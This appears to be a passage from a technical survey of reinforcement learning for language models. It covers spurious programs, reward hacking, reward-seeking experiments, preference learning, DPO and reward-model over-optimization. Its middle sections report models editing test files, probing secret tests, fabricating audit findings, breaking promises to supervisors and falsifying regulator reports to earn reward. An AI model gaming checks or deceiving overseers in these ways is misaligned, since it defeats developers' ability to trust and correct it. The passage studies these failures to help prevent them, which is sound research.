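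Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms from Denotations*, filtered out such programs with invented tables. They asked people to answer the same question about a table with different contents, and discarded the programs whose answers differed from the people's. If an invented table lists Mars at 500 °C and changes nothing else, the temperature program returns Mars and the two spurious ones still return Venus. The method ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs. In the example with 1,000 wrong programs, three further tables would leave about four of them.

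Without a filter, training can settle on a spurious program even though the correct one earns just as much. Suppose the system chooses the correct program 1% of the time, a spurious one 5% of the time and a program that gives a wrong answer 94% of the time. Each program $i$ has a parameter $\theta_i$, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The policy gradient from the previous section then becomes

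$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar R),$$

where $R_i$ is the program's reward and $\bar R$ is the average reward. The bracket is the same for the correct program and the spurious one, since both earn 1. But $p_i$ is five times as large for the spurious program, because the system tries it five times as often, so its parameter rises five times as fast. Following this gradient in small steps until 99% of the answers are right gives:

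| Program | Probability at the start | Probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 0.6% |
| Spurious | 5% | 98.4% |
| Wrong answer | 94% | 1% |

Accuracy rises from 6% to 99% while the correct program becomes rarer. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) reduced this effect by searching for programs more systematically and spreading each update more evenly over the programs that return the right answer. If the two parameters rose equally, the spurious program would stay five times as common as the correct one, but answers on other tables could still make the correct program the more common of the two.

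### Right answers with flawed reasoning

When developers reward a language model for correct final answers, the model's written reasoning takes the place of the program. It is harder to filter than a program because nobody can rerun it on a different table, so someone has to read it.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team had people check every step of solutions in which a seven-billion-parameter model had reached the correct final answer. About 5% of these solutions to grade-school problems contained a reasoning mistake, compared with more than 40% on the hardest set, made up of olympiad problems. Filtering by final answer therefore works worst on hard problems, where developers most want to improve their models.

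Flawed reasoning seems to have been common, even on easy problems, in the small models that Palandye and colleagues trained. If the models were about as accurate on the 45 questions in the reasoning check as on the whole test, at least a quarter of the outcome-trained model's right answers lacked a sound derivation. For the model trained on step scores, the figure is about two-thirds.

A model's reasoning can also drift away from ordinary language. Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that rewarding verifiable answers does not limit how far it can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. In Koller's experiments, drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks that the base model could not already do.

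### Tests passed without doing the task

In programming, the outcome check is usually a set of automated tests. A model can pass them by writing a program that works, writing one that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, or editing the test files. Researchers call the last two reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

How often models do this varies greatly with the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the score in 0.7% of its attempts at one set of software tasks and in 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. METR suggested that the rate may be higher on the research tasks because the model could read their scoring code.

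Greater capability alone has not stopped models from cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. All these rates include only detected cheating.

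Reward hacking can also occur in tasks without a test file. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model as an auditor to investigate other models, in which they had planted hidden behaviours. They first tried rewarding the auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for a correct verdict on the planted behaviour. Under these rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions that it hadn't established.

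### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader is the program or model that scores a system's outputs. Training on outcome scores might produce a model that tries to do the task, or one that predicts what the grader rewards and does that. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second kind a reward-seeker. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

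To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides, in which OpenAI's grader prefers, for example, double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers single ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences, then compared the code that the two copies wrote. The documents described only the preferences and not how AI systems behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

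The experimenters chose fine-tuning because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. They needed two parties with opposite preferences because early trials with one party had failed. In one of them, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was fine-tuned on documents which said that European law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law.

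Let $q_1$ be the share of attempts in which the code has some feature, such as double quotation marks, when the documents say that the grader prefers it and the developer prefers the opposite. Let $q_2$ be the same share when the documents say the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2},$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader.

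The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please the user, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had also favoured the grader, so this may reflect incomplete training more than a faulty measure.

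They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against the leadership and against an invented European law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

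A further experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did so:

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
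| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.75 | 4.2 |

In the second row, the late checkpoint is more honest than the other. A developer who tested both checkpoints only under that belief would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could succeed by falsifying a report to a regulator.

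Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. The invented documents did not mention test files. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Rewarding one kind of cheating had made both models more sensitive to the grader's preferences in general.

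The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run, on mostly short tasks, and a replication on another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable answers and found no such rise. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents extensively before the method worked, and they warn that this makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret.

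### Does the reward determine the aim?

These experiments bear on a more general argument. Several aims fit the reward equally well, training does not separate them, and so the aim that a model acquires depends on something other than the reward. (An "aim" here is whatever rule best predicts the model's behaviour when doing the task and pleasing the grader require different actions.)

Models with different aims can earn the same score. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what the grader rewards score equally well wherever the grader is right. A model might also seek high scores only to avoid modification and so protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a wider family of motivations that are about equally plausible and carry different risks.

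But a model that seeks reward and one that follows the developers' intentions score equally only if the grader makes no mistakes. When the grader is wrong, a reward-seeker that predicts it correctly scores at least as well, and sometimes better. Suppose that 2% of a training set's coding tasks have tests that reject the correct solution and accept a particular wrong one. A perfect reward-seeker scores 100% and a perfectly well-intentioned model scores 98%, so the reward favours the aim that developers don't want.

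Training can separate aims even when their final scores are equal. In the example with three programs, the correct program and the spurious one had the same reward throughout, yet training multiplied the ratio between them about thirtyfold. Aims that would tie at the end of training can also earn different scores at the start. *Physics of RL*, an essay that models the process mathematically, allows skills to differ in both their initial level and how fast they improve. In its simulations, reasoning about reward can start out rare and still win out if it helps a model learn faster, although a model could in principle reach a perfect score without it.

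The reward limits which aims a model can acquire, but which of the remaining aims it acquires depends on where the model started, what it happened to try and how quickly each approach led to reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward can evaluate only the motivations that the model's exploration reaches. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model's aim is good, though this doesn't imply that the aim is bad.

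### Would more varied tasks settle it?

Varied tasks expose many shortcuts. In one video game experiment, an agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin. If the coin's position varies during training, running to the right and going to the coin get different scores. The invented tables exposed spurious programs in the same way.

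Reward-seeking is harder to expose this way. To penalise it, developers would need a task on which it scores worse than the intended behaviour. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards on the new task will do just that. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a broader range of tasks would remove reward-seeking. Tasks on which models tend to misjudge the grader would penalise it, but training on them would also make a model better at predicting the grader.

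More variety could even make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. For example, if 10,000 training attempts are split evenly across 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is practised in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, that number falls to 10, while a strategy that works on every kind is still practised in all 10,000.

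*Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis from its simpler model, in which a greater variety of tasks can offset a lower initial rate of reward-seeking. That result assumes that reasoning about reward improves skill on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as narrower skills do. One reader objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning. If an AI has to master each task anyway to please the grader, then thinking about the grader is extra work.

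This prediction also doesn't fully support the worry about misaligned aims. Trying to do what the user asked works across many tasks too, so variety should also favour it over narrow tricks. The count above doesn't determine which of the two general strategies training will favour, because that depends on the grader's mistakes and on what the model does before training starts. The o3 study can't test the prediction because it followed one run and did not vary the range of tasks.

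### Scoring the method, or starting from better habits

Developers could instead score how a model reached its result. A commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests rewarding a good outcome only when principled reasoning led to it. This would have caught the pupil who crossed out the sixes. It would work less well against a reward-seeker, because a grader also has to score the reasoning, and a model can learn to write what that grader approves of. The step-trained model of Palandye and colleagues received more reward for its calculations but produced fewer well-formed solutions.

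But better scoring has helped in some cases. When Rosu and Wang replaced their original rewards with a judge that compared two investigations of the same target, the auditor's training became more robust to reward hacking. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, which kept false alarms low. The small auditor model they trained matched a much larger one on their overall measure.

Scoring the reasoning also requires that someone can read it. Koller proved that any limit on the drift in a model's language also limits its expected reward. The lost reward may be small on tasks where the base model already has the necessary skills, since the experiments found drift only on novel tasks.

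The remaining reply is that a model's existing habits will determine the outcome, and that developers can choose those habits. The three-program example supports this, since the gradient widens the lead of whichever successful program starts out more common. Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please different parties, and showed that a modest amount of fine-tuning can change whom a model sides with. But they did not train those versions further with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that such habits last.

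Habits also seem to influence what else a model learns when it cheats. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models became misaligned in other ways after learning to hack their rewards. The worst individual examples came from models that received prompts, but some models fine-tuned on synthetic documents misbehaved more often overall. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers use this influence by giving a model a harmless form of reward-seeking in advance. If flawed training then rewards cheating, it should strengthen that motivation rather than a more dangerous one, such as a desire for long-term power.

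## Comparisons instead of scores: learning from human preferences

A program can check a sum or run a set of tests, but it can't reliably tell whether a summary is clear or a robot's walk looks natural, so developers rely on people to judge these. A person could give each output a score, but one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, and a rater who has just seen several good outputs may become stricter. These differences matter much less if the rater sees two outputs side by side and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that it was much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

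People could also demonstrate the task, but they can often judge a performance they couldn't give themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine.

### How a reward gap becomes a choice

To learn rewards from choices, a learner needs a model of how one leads to the other. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If two outputs have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person prefers the first with probability

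$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The link function $\sigma$ turns a reward gap into a probability. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

A gap of 0.2 gives a 55% preference for the better output. With $n$ comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the observed share is about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 390 comparisons to bring the margin down to those five percentage points. Large gaps are easy to detect but hard to measure:

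| Reward gap | Preference for the better output | Comparisons to establish the order | Comparisons to measure the gap to within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 390 | 62 |
| 1 | 73% | 18 | 78 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 6 | 340,000 |

If a hundred people all prefer the same output, its score is clearly higher, but the gap could be 5 or 10. Even with a gap of 5, all hundred would choose the same output about half the time.

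Under this model, a rater would pick the worse output about once in 22,000 comparisons when the gap is 10. People press the wrong button more often than that, and a single slip could make the learner sharply reduce its estimate of the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

### Dueling bandits and chatbots

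The bandit problem with this kind of feedback is called the dueling bandit. In each round, the learner picks two of $K$ actions and finds out which one wins, but not the reward of either. Write $q_{ij}$ for the probability that action $i$ beats action $j$. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the usual definition of regret, which counts both actions. If the best action is $*$, the regret of one round is

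$$\frac{(q_{*i}-\tfrac12)+(q_{*j}-\tfrac12)}{2}.$$

If the best answer beats answer $i$ 60% of the time and answer $j$ 70% of the time, comparing $i$ with $j$ adds 0.15 to the regret. A comparison adds no regret only when the learner compares the best answer with itself, which gives it no new information.

Eight planets form 28 pairs, so a learner that makes no assumptions has to estimate 28 probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model reduces these to seven reward gaps. If Venus beats Mercury with odds of 3 to 1 and Mercury beats Mars with odds of 2 to 1, then under the model Venus beats Mars with odds of 6 to 1.

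Training a chatbot on preferences is usually a contextual version of this problem, with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. The model writes one token at a time, but the rater judges only the finished response, and nothing outside the model changes while it writes. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the standard method as solving a one-step problem. That treatment no longer works when a response affects what the user asks next, or when an agent's action changes the files it works on. Developers also often collect all the comparisons in advance, whereas a dueling bandit chooses what to compare as it learns.

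### The reward-model pipeline

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers train a reward model to predict them. They typically start with a language model that has learned from examples of good responses. It writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, and people choose between them. The reward model is often a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Developers adjust it to minimise

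$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the reward model rates the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss is 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

Some developers ask people to rank several responses at once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, trained on the pairs separately. Zhu and colleagues proved that this works, but that fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently.

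The language model then learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's responses. The best policy for this objective is

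$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, and the better one has 1 more point of reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better answer's share rises to 45%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 99.96%.

Two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, and Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could work with neural networks and complex tasks. People compared clips one to two seconds long, usually taking three to five seconds to choose. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning from the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, it had mixed results with 5,500 comparisons. In a driving game, people favoured any progress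 towards overtaking, and the learner did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's score. In another game, the learner never passed the first level, possibly because the short clips were too confusing to judge. The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

The researchers also tried fitting the reward model only to comparisons collected at the start of training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

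### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the better answer went from 10% to 45%, a log-ratio of 1.51, and the plain one went from 90% to 55%, a log-ratio of $-0.49$. The difference is 2, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives back the reward gap of 1. Nobody can easily calculate $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels out of the comparison. Putting this expression for the reward into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

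$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The update is larger for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. Without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, the method controlled the sentiment of text better than the standard pipeline and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

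The method is simpler because the model doesn't have to write responses during training. But this means it learns only from responses that people have already compared, whereas a reward model can score new ones. This may explain why *Efficient Exploration at Scale* found that methods without a reward model were not competitive when new comparisons kept arriving during training.

### Converting comparisons into rewards

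Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that under certain conditions, learning from preferences need not take more episodes than learning from rewards. A single comparison gives less information than the two rewards would, but the result holds because a learner can convert comparisons into rewards and pass them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

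Their method keeps a set of candidate reward functions and one fixed reference episode. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new episode, the method uses each candidate to calculate the difference in reward between that episode and the reference. If the candidates roughly agree, it returns that difference without asking anyone. Otherwise it asks people to compare the two episodes many times and uses the inverse of the link function to convert the share of choices favouring the new episode into a difference in reward. If 731 out of 1,000 choices favour the new episode, its reward is about 1 point higher. The method then discards candidates that don't fit the results.

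The algorithm needs as many episodes as it would with true rewards, provided that it tolerates small errors in them. The number of comparisons is at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the set of reward functions, $g$ is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the gaps that can occur. The number of comparisons does not depend on how hard the rest of the task is to learn, so the method saves the most human effort when the reward is simple and the task is not.

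The slope matters because converting a choice frequency into a reward divides any error in the frequency by the slope. For the Bradley–Terry model, $\alpha$ is 0.197 if gaps never exceed 1, but 0.000045 if they can reach 10. Since the formula contains $\alpha^2$, the bound on the number of comparisons is about 19 million times larger in the second case. If each step of an episode can earn up to 1 point, the largest gap equals the number of steps, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

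Rescaling the rewards does not remove the problem, because people's choices determine the unit. A gap of 1 means a 73% preference, so if people almost always agree that one episode is better, the gap must be large. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could avoid the exponential growth. A practical remedy is to compare episodes of similar quality. Measuring a gap of 10 to within 0.5 takes about 340,000 direct comparisons, but about 7,800 with nine intermediate episodes spaced 1 point apart.

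Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, replace the fixed reference with an episode from the previous policy, so the standard of comparison rises as the learner improves. They advise against taking both episodes from the latest policy because the two become nearly identical as the policy settles. Their algorithm requests a comparison only if reward functions drawn at random from the plausible ones differ on the pair.

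### What choices leave undetermined

These results assume that the learner knows the link function. Wang and colleagues proved that without this knowledge, the best policy can be impossible to identify even with unlimited comparisons. In their example, people prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 70% of the time, outcome 2 to outcome 3 80% of the time, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 90.3% of the time. Two explanations fit these figures:

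| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Gamble: 61% outcome 1, 39% outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards under the Bradley–Terry link | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Rewards under another link | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

If a learner can choose between outcome 2 for certain and the gamble, it should choose outcome 2 under the first explanation and the gamble under the second. The wrong choice loses only about 1% of the range from the worst outcome to the best, so in this case a slightly wrong link function does little harm.

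The loss can be much larger when the link function has no slope. Suppose people always pick the better outcome, however small the difference. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and $-1$ then lead to the same choices as rewards of 1, 0 and $-0.5$. The middle outcome is worth 0 in both cases, but an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth $-0.25$ in the first case and $+0.25$ in the second. People who never make mistakes reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the learner infers these distances from how often people choose the worse option.

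Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, show how a learner can go wrong even when raters are perfectly consistent. Suppose one action earns 10 points 10% of the time and 0.9 points otherwise, and another always earns 1 point. The first is better on average, at 1.81 points, but loses 90% of single comparisons. They instead ask people which of two batches of episodes is better on average. With ten episodes in each batch, the first action wins 65% of the time, because a single 10-point reward is enough to win the comparison. Their algorithm finds the best policy without estimating any rewards, but people have to read or watch many episodes for each answer.

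A system needs only the ranking of several finished responses to pick the best one. The standard training objective also depends on how far apart their rewards are, because it weighs reward against divergence from the starting model.

Comparisons also leave the zero point unknown. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the choices. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best policy either, so this ambiguity is harmless in training. But it means the reward can't show whether a response is good in absolute terms. If the rater sees only part of what the system did, even the order of the responses may be wrong.

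### Preferences that no single reward can express

If output A has a higher reward than B, and B has a higher reward than C, then A must have a higher reward than C. People's preferences can instead form a cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which individuals had such preferences. A group can also have cyclic preferences even when each member's are consistent. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A.

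A reward model trained on cyclic preferences still assigns a number to each response. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the responses by their total wins, so A comes first. A chatbot trained to give the response with the highest reward would always answer A, although people prefer C to A.

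An alternative goal is the von Neumann winner, a policy that on average wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. One always exists, but it may have to choose at random. In this example, it answers A a sixth of the time, B a sixth of the time and C two-thirds of the time. C gets the largest share even though A has the most wins, because most of A's wins are against B, which is a weak response.

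Wang and colleagues show that a learner can find such a policy by playing a game against a copy of itself, in which each copy is rewarded when people prefer its output to the other's. If people judge only the final situation, ordinary algorithms for rewards that change are enough. Each round of the game requires a human judgement, so this approach needs more of them than the method that converts comparisons into rewards.

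### When training outruns the reward model

Training a language model to maximize a reward model's scores can raise the scores while making the responses worse, which researchers call over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying human raters. They treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

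They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \ln d),$$

with constants that depend on the size of the proxy and its data. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

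The penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings, but it suggests that the penalty reduces over-optimization only by reducing how much the model is optimized overall.

Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Gao and colleagues calculated what happens if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, where the reward and the noise both have bell-shaped distributions. If the two vary equally, a gain of 2 points in proxy score brings a gain of 1 point in true reward, so the score exaggerates the progress, but quality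 still improves.

Quality can fall when the reward model greatly overrates a few rare responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model kept apologising until training collapsed. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can produce a rise and then a fall. A model writes a good response (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and an empty apology (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 for an apology. The formula for the best policy gives:

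| Penalty $\beta$ | Average reward | Average quality | Share of apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

At first, most of the improvement comes from replacing mediocre responses with good ones. Later, apologies replace the good ones. A test of the reward model on the starting model's responses would hardly reveal the problem, because only 2% of those are apologies.

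*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct preference optimization and similar methods also over-optimize, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods' results. Correcting for response length didn't help and may have made over-optimization worse. Collecting new comparisons helps more, as it did in Pong, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews an analysis in which each round of retraining the reward model brought a smaller improvement than the last.

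Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}.$$

In their model, the quality of responses follows a bell curve, and a learner can recognise a response as good only if it appeared in a comparison. More comparisons let it choose from more responses, but the best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is only about one and a half times as far above average as the best of 100. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that the divergence developers allow should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 3,000 comparisons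 to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about a quarter.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Aouad and colleagues assume that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, tests how much a learner gains by choosing its own pairs. The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured how often a rater preferred its responses to those of the original model. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their algorithm matched standard training on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance.

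Part of the gain comes from updating both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that updates the language model. Normally, the signal is positive and raises the probability of a response if the reward model gives it more than a 50% chance of winning. Otherwise, the signal lowers that probability. If the two responses in a pair would have had signals of $+0.2$ and $-0.2$, a nudge of 0.05 changes them to $+0.25$ and $-0.15$. The evidence for the nudge is experimental and doesn't include a theory of why it works.

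The remaining gain comes from the choice of pairs. The researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, each trained to predict separately, which increased its size by less than 5%. They call the result an epistemic neural network because disagreement among the predictions shows uncertainty that more data could reduce. If all 100 networks give a response a 50% chance of winning, asking a rater would reveal little because the predictions already agree. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the rater's choice will show which half is closer to the truth.

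For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. To get feedback, the algorithm selects the pair on which the networks disagree most. In one example, where the task was to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral". In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried a similar approach with three networks and found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

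The paper also projects that the advantage will grow to a thousandfold, with one million comparisons achieving what standard training would need a billion to achieve. This is an extrapolation from fitted curves. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection for standard training extends to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they had. A large saving in data can also correspond to a modest difference in quality. If Aouad and colleagues' formula applied to standard training here, using 200,000 comparisons instead of 20,000 would increase its gain by only about 11%.

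Even the measured tenfold saving comes from a simulated rater, a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The rater chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so its preferences contained no cycles, and the learner's reward model assumed the correct link function. The simulated rater also judged the final responses. If the language model had learned to exploit the rater's errors, its win rate would have gone up whether or not real people would have preferred the responses.

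## How much information a reward carries

A person's choice between two responses has two possible results, and so does a test that a program passes or fails. Each gives the learner at most one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer can carry, however long the response is. In ordinary language model training, the model learns from every word. People often argue from this difference that reinforcement learning provides too little information.

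The argument relies on a few definitions from information theory. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits when it happens, which is 1 bit for a coin landing heads and 10 bits for something with a chance of 1 in 1,024. The entropy $H$ of a message is the average of this over everything the message could have been. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, use these ideas to analyse what a learner should find out. The information that a message $Y$ gives about an unknown $X$ is the amount by which it reduces the entropy of $X$ on average:

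$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

By a rule called the data-processing inequality, nothing that a learner calculates from $Y$ alone can contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does.

### Bits per token

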